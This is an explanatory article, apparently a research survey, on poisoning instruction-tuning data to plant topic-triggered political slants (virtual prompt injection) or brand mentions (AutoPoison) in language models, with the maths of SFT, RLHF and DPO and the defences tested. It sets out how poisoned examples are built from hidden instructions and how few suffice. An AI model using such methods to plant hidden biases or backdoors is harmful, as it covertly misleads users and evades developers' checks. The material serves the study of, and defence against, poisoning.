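# Sentiment Steering and Content Injection in Instruction Tuning, and What Later Alignment Training Does to Them

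## What are these poisons, and what training follows instruction tuning?

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants examples in a machine learning model's training data to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. Large language models are open to this during instruction tuning, when they learn to answer requests by imitating example answers. For example, a poisoned model asked to "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan." might give a fluent, relevant answer that leans against the plan, though nothing in the request called for that. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) use this request to illustrate their attack in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 training examples of Alpaca, an early open chat model, with questions about Biden and subtly negative answers to them. The poisoned model gave negative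 answers to 44.5% of 200 test questions about Biden, compared with none from a clean Alpaca, and did about as well as before on general requests.

After instruction tuning, developers usually train the model further on judgements about which of two answers is better, on refusing dangerous requests, and, more recently, on tasks that a program can grade. The attacker may have no influence over any of this later data. Whether the planted bias survives depends on what these stages reward and whether their data cover the targeted topic.

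### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may follow with more quiz questions.

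Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next comes preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a later one derived from it that needs less compute. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as using a rule-based checker in place of a learned judge.

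This order of training goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used instruction-following model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's own attempts. The SFT data held about 13,000 prompts and the ranking data 33,000. The 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning all came from people using OpenAI's models through its online interface. So users already supplied many of the prompts, though contractors wrote the answers that the model learned to imitate.

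Other models now write much of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data of its Olmo 3 models, which makes its sources unusually easy to trace. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe about 2.27 million SFT examples for their smaller reasoning model. The prompts come largely from public collections, including 83,054 from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots, and models from other organisations wrote many of the answers. The team also assembled 200,000 pairs of answers for preference optimization. A large Qwen model wrote the answer labelled better in each pair, a very small one wrote the answer labelled worse, and nobody compared the two. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in another part of the Olmo 3 preference data, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*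 (2026). The last stage used roughly 105,000 prompts. Programs check the answers to prompts that involve mathematics, code or precise instructions, but about a fifth of the prompts are general chat, and a language model scores the answers to those.

Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. This recipe mixes safety examples into the SFT and preference data instead of giving them a separate stage. They make up about 6% of the preference prompts for the reasoning models.

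No team reads two million examples individually, so developers filter them by rule. Ettinger and colleagues removed SFT examples that named other model developers, and examples whose reasoning showed an excess of Chinese political values. Developers evidently screen for slants they expect, but someone would have to anticipate a slant on a particular senator or hamburger chain before writing a rule against it.

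### What each stage optimizes

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out the objectives of the main stages side by side. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the example answer to it, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ produces $y$ when given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the example answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. Each planted pair counts as much as a clean one. In the Biden case, planted pairs make up only 1% of the average, but if the clean data seldom mention Biden, the model learns how to discuss him mostly from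 the planted pairs.

RLHF needs a scoring function before it can train the model. Annotators compare two answers to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In each triple from the preference data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number, a score for answer $y$ to request $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the gap between two scores becomes a predicted chance of winning. The language model then trains against the scores:

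$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The requests $x$ now come from a pool of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, and the model writes the answers itself, which is denoted $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$. The first term is the average score of those answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures this drift by averaging, over the current model's answers, the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is under the current model than under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Developers usually maximize this objective with an algorithm called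 PPO (proximal policy optimization).

The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. But if SFT was poisoned, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the poisoned model, so the penalty also keeps the new model close to that model's slant.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the model that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

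$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best model $\pi^{*}$ thus takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward; $Z(x)$ only rescales them so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Now let $h(x,y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. Putting the difference in rewards into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^{*}$, yields the DPO loss:

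$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\log\big(h(x,y_w)/h(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The ratio $h$ is above 1 for an answer that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model, and below 1 for one that it has made less likely. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, which shows how each example changes the weights. Each pair pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, most strongly when the ratios still rank the two in the wrong order.

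Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces $r(x,y)$ with a score computed by a program, for instance 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. Ettinger and colleagues have the model write a group of answers to each prompt, then raise the probability of those that score above the group's average. They discard groups in which every answer scored the same, because these provide no training signal. They also drop the KL penalty and describe doing so as common practice. Without it, no explicit term keeps the trained model close to the one it started from, whether that one was poisoned or clean.

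### The vocabulary of poisoning

A poisoned model that misbehaves only under some condition has a backdoor, and the condition is its trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters. It may also be a trigger scenario, a kind of request that one can describe but not list in full, such as any question about Joe Biden. Sanderson and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x))\in\mathcal{B}\big].$$

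The tester takes test requests $x$ from the set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, adds the trigger with the operation $\mathcal{T}$, and counts how often the finished model $\pi_{\text{final}}$ gives an answer in the set $\mathcal{B}$ of unwanted answers. When the trigger is a scenario, there is nothing to add, so the tester collects requests that fit the description. To decide whether an answer belongs to $\mathcal{B}$, the tester can sometimes just search for a brand name, but a person or an automated judge has to assess the tone when the target is a political slant.

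The rate can mislead when a clean model shows the behaviour too. Clean Alpaca was already negative in 10% of its answers on abortion; poisoning raised that to 32%, so the attack accounts for 22 points. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, build the subtraction into their measure. (Their attack is a different one, since they poison the preference data itself and leave SFT alone.)

The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that an attacker has planted, also needs care because it is calculated from different totals in different studies. Yan and colleagues divide by the whole training set, and their main rate of 1% means 520 examples. Sanderson and colleagues, who plant a backdoor among refusals, divide by the 4,500 refusal examples in a set of 24,500, so their 2% is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole set.

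### A phrase, a topic, or no trigger at all

The oldest kind of trigger is a fixed phrase, such as "I need an honest answer, no games," which Sanderson and colleagues chose. An odd phrase helps hide the backdoor because users are unlikely to set it off by accident, but someone has to type the phrase for the attack to work. A name is also a fixed string, but ordinary users type it all the time without knowing that it does anything. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also covers triggers based on a sentence's syntax or style.

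Virtual prompt injection, the attack in the Biden case, uses the topic as the trigger. The planted examples ask about the topic in many ways, and the model has to learn what they have in common. In principle, a question could then activate the slant without containing any particular word. The slant also stays mostly on its topic. Yan and colleagues found that the model poisoned against Biden was negative about Kamala Harris in 1.5% of answers, compared with none for the clean model.

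The third design has no trigger, so by the definition above it is poisoning without a backdoor. AutoPoison, the attack in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), teaches a model to work a brand name such as McDonald's into answers to ordinary requests on any subject. A tester only has to notice that a brand turns up too often, not guess a secret condition. Any later training on ordinary requests can also affect this behaviour, whereas such training may never include the topic that triggers a slant.

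### Why these are not jailbreak backdoors

Much research on planted behaviour concerns a different goal, which is to make the model comply with harmful requests. In a jailbreak backdoor, the poisoned examples add a trigger phrase to a harmful request and replace the refusal with a compliant answer. A person who knows the phrase can later use it to get, say, instructions for a weapon. That person takes part in the attack, and the answer breaks a rule that the developer has written down and probably trained the model to follow.

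Steering and brand insertion affect people who are using the model normally. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a user asks for an overview of Biden's stance on preventing gun violence. Clean Alpaca called Biden a strong supporter of prevention and listed his measures. The model trained to be negative about him listed several of the same measures, but added that many critics thought them too weak and that Biden had not done enough. An editor might accept either answer, since such critics exist and a model forbidden to mention them would be worse. The bias is visible only across many answers, where the share of negative ones rises from 0% to 44.5%, and no single user sees that many.

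Automatic grading can pick up some of the slant. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10, the negative slant lowered the average on Biden questions from 7.3 to 5.3. But a low grade for one-sidedness is a much weaker signal than a broken safety rule, so caution is needed when applying results on jailbreak backdoors to steering.

### The precursors

*Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, introduced the idea of slanting a model's answers while keeping them plausible. Earlier backdoors made a model produce a wrong label or a fixed string. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expanded the idea later that year in *Spinning Language Models*, where they observed that a news article has many acceptable summaries, so an attacker can make the model favour flattering ones whenever a chosen name appears. They called this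 a meta-backdoor because the model still does its main task properly while also satisfying the attacker's second task.

To build one, they fed the summarizer's output into a sentiment classifier during training and rewarded the summarizer when the classifier returned "positive". The summarizer outputs probabilities over words, and picking actual words from them would block the training signal, so they passed the classifier a probability-weighted blend of word vectors instead. On BBC articles containing the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, while word overlap with human-written summaries hardly fell.

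This method requires control of the training process. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried poisoning the data alone, adding 79,960 slanted summaries to 204,045 clean ones, and got 53.7%. That is a poisoning rate of about 28%, which is very high by later standards. In another test, they fine-tuned the slanted summarizer on clean BBC summaries, and the excess of positive summaries shrank from 24.1 points to 3.6. This is an early sign that clean training can weaken a slant, but the model was small, and the clean data retrained it on the same task that carried the slant, which is very different from preference optimization on general chat.

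*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) extended poisoning attacks to models that follow instructions across many tasks. It pointed out that some instruction collections accept submissions from anyone, and that OpenAI trained on its users' prompts. The attacker plants sentences that contain a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", and labels them "positive". After training on 100 falsely labelled examples, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive, on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. When the attacker used only correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would pass, the figure was 55.6%. The larger models in this test were easier to poison than the smallest.

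These were mostly classification errors, which anyone who knows the right answer can spot. Later in 2023, virtual prompt injection and AutoPoison extended poisoning to open-ended answers. Wan and colleagues mention in a footnote that developers had begun using RLHF after instruction tuning, but they don't examine its effect on the poison.

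## How does virtual prompt injection bias answers on a chosen topic?

The labels that Wan and colleagues planted were mostly errors. An open-ended question about a politician has no single correct answer, so an attacker who wants to slant the response needs another way to specify the goal. In virtual prompt injection (VPI), Yan and colleagues specify it with an instruction in ordinary English, and train the model to answer certain questions as if they included that instruction. They call the instruction a virtual prompt because nobody types it.

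### The definition and the threat model

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible requests. The attacker chooses a virtual prompt $p$ and a trigger scenario $\mathcal{X}_t$, which is a subset of $\mathcal{X}$. In a fully successful attack, the model's answer $M(x)$ to any request $x$ is

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a proper answer to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t,\\ \text{a proper answer to } x & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

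where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The word "proper" rules out crude results. An answer that insulted Biden and ignored his health care plan would not count, because a model that had really received both the question and the instruction would still discuss the plan. The second line keeps the attack hidden, since developers test their models mostly on general requests.

A virtual prompt can also be benign. In the first version of their paper, *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) also planted an instruction to reason step by step on mathematics problems. Alpaca's accuracy on school-level problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, though some of the gain may come from the extra worked examples rather than the virtual prompt.

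Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who creates or distributes training data and can get a few examples into the instruction-tuning set. The attacker cannot change the training algorithm or access the model once it is in use. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker must put text into the model's input, for instance by planting it on a web page that the model will read. Virtual prompt injection leaves the inputs clean, so a developer who inspects them will find no sign of the attack.

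### How the poisoned examples are made

The published method has four steps. Yan and colleagues first had ChatGPT write a varied set of questions about the target topic, using the procedure that had produced Alpaca's training questions, and discarded those that were too similar in wording. They then added the virtual prompt to each question and had a teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answer the combined text. Next, they paired each slanted answer with the question alone, without the virtual prompt. Finally, they replaced randomly chosen clean examples in the training set with these pairs.

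The virtual prompt in the experiments was milder than "describe Biden negatively". It called for a slight shift in tone, and only where that would fit. The same teacher model wrote both the poisoned answers and Alpaca's clean ones, so the poisoned answers probably don't stand out by their style.

Earlier work had trained models to behave as though a prompt were present. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) called this context distillation and used it to build a prompt for helpful, honest behaviour into the weights, so that the prompt no longer takes up room in the input. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) treated it as a general way for models to learn. In that earlier work, the developer chooses the prompt, which usually applies to every input. Yan and colleagues restricted the effect to one topic and put the training examples into someone else's data.

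### Why the model learns an instruction it never sees

The training examples leave out the virtual prompt, which asked for criticism of Biden. The critical answers would already have been fairly likely if the prompt had been included, but they are unlikely without it, so the weights have to change to produce them. A general tendency to criticize Biden makes all 520 answers more likely at once, though the model could in principle memorize each one separately. This tendency also carries over to new questions about Biden.

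According to Yan and colleagues, the model has to learn the boundaries of the trigger scenario and the meaning of the virtual prompt. The poisoned answers demonstrate the meaning. The variety of the questions shows how far the topic extends, while the clean examples, which make up 99% of the data, keep the model's behaviour normal elsewhere.

The reverse experiment supports this account. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with a line in each example stating that the model always speaks Spanish, and removed the line for testing. This model answered in English, still often in capitals. Leaving the instruction in the training examples therefore largely prevented the model from learning the habit, whereas in VPI the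 attacker removes the instruction. In their other experiments, irrelevant text did not have this protective effect; the line had to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest a likely mechanism, which is that a less surprising answer puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They did not test political slants, so this is indirect evidence about VPI.

### How far the answers moved

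Yan and colleagues ran their main experiments on the version of Alpaca with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is built on Meta's first Llama model. They ran six steering attacks, one positive and one negative for each of Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion, all at the 1% poisoning rate. They tested each model on 200 new questions about its topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the answers.

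The table gives the percentage of answers with the intended slant. In the rows marked "told to slant", the testers typed the virtual prompt into each question.

| Model | Biden, negative | OpenAI, negative | Abortion, negative | Biden, positive | OpenAI, positive | Abortion, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 35.5 |
| Clean Alpaca, told to slant | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 61.5 |
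| Alpaca with AutoPoison data | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 50.5 |
| Alpaca with VPI data | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| Teacher, told to slant | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 83.5 |

VPI slanted Alpaca's answers more than explicitly instructing the model to slant them did. Alpaca is a weak model that follows such an instruction poorly, but the poisoned examples let it copy how a stronger teacher model followed it. For negative steering, the poisoned models came within five points of the teacher on every topic. Yan and colleagues also trained a control model on the same added questions about each topic, but with ordinary answers. It was negative about Biden in 0.5% of its answers, so the added questions about Biden do not by themselves explain the effect.

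Abortion was much harder to slant negatively than OpenAI. Yan and colleagues suspect that pretraining matters, because the model was trained on decades of argument about abortion, whereas OpenAI is a fairly recent subject on which its views are easier to override. The positive results fit this explanation poorly. Positive poison raised the favourable share of answers on abortion by 37.5 points, the largest gain of the three topics, although the other two had little room to rise. A simpler explanation is that the teacher model, text-davinci-003, set the limit. It was negative about abortion in only 34% of answers when told to be, and the poisoned model could hardly learn more slant than its examples contained.

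For the AutoPoison comparison, Yan and colleagues added the same virtual prompt to randomly chosen Alpaca questions, as AutoPoison does, instead of to questions about the topic. Few of those questions would have led the teacher to mention Biden, so the training data contained little of the slant. The result shows that on-topic questions matter when the target is one topic, but not that AutoPoison is weaker at its own task of making a model insert content into answers on any subject.

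Yan and colleagues also tried a different kind of virtual prompt, which told the model to insert a harmless print statement into any Python code it wrote. The poisoned model did so in 39.6% of 164 programming problems, and solved slightly more of the problems than clean Alpaca. The teacher model, when given the instruction explicitly, inserted the statement in 95.7%, so this behaviour was much harder to pass on than a slant. Yan and colleagues think the line looked like noise during training because it was unrelated to the problem. The same poison hardly affected Java, where the statement appeared in 3% of answers.

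### Fewer examples, larger models and neighbouring topics

The attack needs very little data. With 26 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. With 52 examples it reached 40%. The share leveled off at a poisoning rate of about 1%, and doubling the number of poisoned examples to 1,040 did not raise it further. Some test questions leave no room for criticism, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. Code injection, by comparison, did not start to work until the poisoning rate reached 0.5%.

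One reason so few poisoned examples suffice is that the original data contains very few requests on the same topic. Yan and colleagues counted only seven requests in Alpaca's original data that mention Biden, so even the smallest set of poisoned examples outnumbered them by nearly four to one.

Moving to a model with 13 billion parameters changed the negative steering results little, but made code injection less effective. To test larger models, Yan and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the share of negative answers rose from 33% to 40.5% for Biden, from 61% to 72.5% for OpenAI, and from 16% to 28% for abortion. They conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. With 200 questions, a rate near 40% has a margin of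 error of about seven points either way, so no single rise is strong evidence, but all three shares rose. The attack on abortion barely worked at 7 billion parameters under LoRA, where the 16% share compares with 12.5% for the clean model. All these models belong to the first Llama family, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no negative answers about Biden from three base models given the same attack.

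For each attack, Yan and colleagues also asked the poisoned model about nine related topics. The share of negative answers about Donald Trump rose from 35.5% to 36% in the model poisoned on Biden, and the share about censorship rose from 52.2% to 54.6% in the model poisoned on abortion. The largest change in all 27 comparisons was for DeepMind, where the share rose from 6.2% to 11.5% in the model poisoned on OpenAI. Topics more similar to the target tended to shift slightly more.

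This narrowness limits what the poison can have changed inside the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA fine-tuning often amounts to adding one constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushes it towards a general concept. This was enough even for backdoors, which seem to require different behaviour under different conditions. But a constant push towards criticism in general would also have slanted the answers about Trump. If Alpaca's slant works this way, the concept must be about as narrow as "Biden's failings", which would have little influence on an answer about anyone else.

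### What the slant costs in quality

Negative steering lowered the average grade GPT-4 gave the answers from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. GPT-4 graded the answers with only the plain question, not the virtual prompt. Positive steering lowered the averages less, to 6.6 for Biden, 6.0 for OpenAI and 6.7 for abortion.

When the teacher received the negative instruction about Biden openly, its grade fell from 7.8 to 5.7, almost exactly as much as Alpaca's. Yan and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the slant, which GPT-4 detected and penalized, and not to a loss of competence in the poisoned models. When they read some of the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to spot without checking other sources.

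The size of the drop depends heavily on the grader. ChatGPT did the grading in the first version of the paper. The rates of slanted answers are identical in both versions, so presumably only the grader changed. ChatGPT also marked down the negative answers about Biden, from 7.6 to 6.2, and about OpenAI, from 7.7 to 6.0. But it gave the slanted answers on abortion 7.9 in both directions, compared with 7.7 for the clean ones, and positive steering on the other two topics lowered the score by at most 0.3 points. Yan and colleagues suspected at the time that ChatGPT, like people, prefers positive text. Later preference training may therefore penalize a planted slant strongly or not at all, depending on the grader.

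### Can a model measure sentiment?

The headline rates also depend on ChatGPT's judgement. It scored each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, and Yan and colleagues counted any score below zero as negative, so a mildly negative answer counts as much as a strongly negative one. The rate also doesn't change when poisoning makes an already negative answer more negative. When asked about the long-term effects of abortion, clean Alpaca listed medical and psychological harms and scored −3. The negatively poisoned model called the effects devastating and scored −4, but both answers count as negative.

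Sentiment also differs from stance. Bestvater and Monroe point out in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that political researchers often want to measure a text's stance towards a target, while the usual tools measure its overall tone. An angry attack on abortion bans, for example, is negative in tone but favourable to abortion rights. Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by having ChatGPT rate sentiment towards the named topic, but "sentiment towards abortion" could still refer to the procedure, the right to it or the public argument.

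The judge may itself be biased. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and had seven models label the sentiment towards each politician. All seven models' labels changed with the name, and they tended to favour politicians of the left and centre over those of the right. So some of the gap between clean Alpaca's 0% for Biden and 35.5% for Trump may come from the judge. Comparing a clean and a poisoned model on the same topic is more reliable, because a constant bias affects both.

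More recent work suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in subtle political text. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared nine models with human readers on the sentiment of comments and found close agreement, with an average weighted kappa of 0.896 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three people rated how far 100 political answers leaned left or right, and the models' average scores correlated with the people's at only 0.626. The sample was deliberately hard, drawn from the condition in which the model judges agreed least with one another. A slant that the attacker has asked to be subtle is probably more like these political answers than the comments.

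Using several judges helps only with errors they don't share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three judge models chosen for their different political leanings. The judges agreed closely, but they did not place a deliberately balanced answer exactly at the centre. Yan and colleagues used one judge. OpenAI built every model in their pipeline except Alpaca, including the model that wrote the questions, the teacher, the sentiment judge and the quality grader. This is an obvious weakness when the topic is OpenAI.

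These limitations don't cast doubt on the main effect, because a rise from 0% to 44.5% on the same questions, with the same judge, is far too large to be a rating error. But differences of a few points, or between topics, are less reliable.

### Two defences

The training data omits the virtual prompt, so each poisoned answer fits its question slightly less well than it should. Yan and colleagues tried to use this mismatch to remove poisoned examples, with a filter from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that trimmed Alpaca's data for quality. The developer has ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example from 0 to 5, without mentioning any attack, and keeps only those that score above a threshold.

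The filter worked well against code injection and against negative steering on Biden and OpenAI. It left about 14 of the 520 negative Biden examples, and the model trained on the filtered data showed about as little slant as one trained on clean data. The filter also stopped positive steering on OpenAI, but it was less effective against steering on abortion in either direction. It failed most clearly against positive steering on Biden, where the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. At that rate, roughly 106 poisoned examples survived, or 20% of them, compared with 18% of the clean ones, so the filter did no better than chance at telling them apart. Yan and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's bias toward positive text. The slant still weakened somewhat, perhaps because the filter had removed four fifths of the poisoned examples.

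The filter discarded most of the training data, keeping only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples in each set. The 14 poisoned Biden examples that passed the filter made up 0.15% of their set, three times the share that produced 26% negative answers in the earlier experiment, but had little effect. Either the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, or those 14 were the mildest. The difference matters for a developer with two million examples, because 0.05% of that set would be a thousand poisoned examples.

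The second defence leaves the poisoned model unchanged and adds a sentence to each request asking for an accurate, unbiased answer. On Alpaca, this had almost no effect on sentiment steering but helped somewhat against code injection. Yan and colleagues conclude that intervening only when the model is in use may not be enough to correct a bias it learned in training.

### Clean data, but no later training

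Yan and colleagues don't train a poisoned model further in any of their experiments. The closest experiment adds clean examples on the same topic during instruction tuning itself. With poison at 0.5% of the data, the model was negative about Biden in 44.5% of its answers. Adding an equal amount of ordinary questions and answers about Biden cut this to 21.5%, and adding twice as much cut it to 13%. Clean examples also reduced code injection, from 29.3% with no clean Python examples to 1.2% with the most.

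On-topic clean data can evidently weaken the slant, but here the model was trained on clean and poisoned examples together, before the slant was established. Clean training afterwards might have a larger or smaller effect. Yan and colleagues also doubt that this defence is practical against steering, because a developer can easily add more Python examples but cannot cover every controversial subject an attacker might choose.

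On the Hugging Face page for *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, a reader objected that the poisoned data apparently has to enter at the final fine-tuning step to work. The reply on the paper's behalf was that developers rarely check the data they download and that instruction-tuning sets are small enough for a few dozen examples to matter. It did not address whether further training would remove the bias.

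## How does AutoPoison put brand names into ordinary answers?

AutoPoison, which Shu and colleagues describe in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, can affect a model's answers on any topic, whereas a virtual prompt changes its answers on one topic. In their main example, a model mentions McDonald's when a user asks about Japanese hot springs or software. They compare the motive to search engine optimization, since people have begun to use chatbots in place of search engines. They also note that a model's owner could use the method to place advertising.

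### From an added instruction to a planted example

The attacker begins with an ordinary training pair, a request $x$ and its answer $y$, and puts an instruction $c$ in front of the request. In the main attack, $c$ was: "Answer the following questions and include "McDonald's" in your answer:". A second language model, the oracle $\mathcal{O}$, answers the combined text. The attacker then discards $c$ and swaps the new answer in for the old one:

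$$(x,\,y)\;\longrightarrow\;(x,\,y_{\text{adv}}),\qquad y_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal{O}(c\oplus x).$$

The training set now pairs the original request with an answer that responds to it and also names the brand. As with a virtual prompt, the instruction to name the brand never appears in the data. But Shu and colleagues pick the requests at random from the training set, so nothing about a request predicts whether its answer is poisoned.

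The oracle was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The published pipeline doesn't check the oracle's answers, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that some may not follow the added instruction. Like Yan and colleagues, they assume an attacker who can only add data.

### What "clean-label" means for open-ended answers

Shu and colleagues call their attack clean-label, a term from research on classifiers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* defines a clean-label poison as one in which a human would judge every planted label correct. Open-ended requests have no single correct label, so Shu and colleagues treat the answer as the label and require it to be meaningful and grammatical. This rules out random text, one of the outcomes Wan and colleagues produced.

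The requirement is fairly weak, because a grammatical answer can still be false. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. The review suggests counting how many planted examples a human labeller would dispute. Shu and colleagues used automatic measures of text quality instead, so it is unclear how many of their planted answers a careful reader would accept.

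### Why the planted answers are easy to learn

The SFT loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$-\log\pi(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the model already expected adds almost nothing to the sum. Shu and colleagues argue that text written by one language model is predictable to another, so fine-tuning can make it more likely without changing the model much. In a fluent answer about a dinner party, the main surprise is the brand name and the few words that lead up to it, so presumably most of the pressure to change falls there.

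For comparison, the researchers also made poisoned answers by hand, inserting the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random position in the original answer. The table compares the text of both kinds of poisoned answers with the 5,200 original answers. It also covers a second attack, over-refusal, in which the planted answers decline the request.

| Training answers | Perplexity (lower is better) | Coherence | MAUVE |
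|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand inserted by hand | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Brand added by AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Fixed refusal written by hand | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Refusal written by AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the open chat model Vicuna-7B, predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token. AutoPoison's brand answers have 25% higher perplexity than the original answers, compared with 89% higher for hand-made brand answers.

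Inserting the brand by hand scores better on the other two measures, coherence and MAUVE. Coherence measures how similar the request and the answer are after another network turns each into a vector, and MAUVE compares a whole set of answers with the original set. Hand insertion does better on both because it changes only one short phrase, even if that phrase lands in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The oracle has to work the brand into the whole answer, which probably makes the answer stray from the request. AutoPoison's brand answers are therefore more fluent than the hand-made ones but less relevant.

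The hand-made poison had much less effect on the trained models. It raised the number of brand mentions so little that Shu and colleagues plotted raw counts to make the difference from a clean model visible. This fits their argument about predictable text, but the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from another one. The hand-made poison puts the phrase in a random position, which doesn't show the model when to produce it, whereas the oracle puts the brand where it more or less fits.

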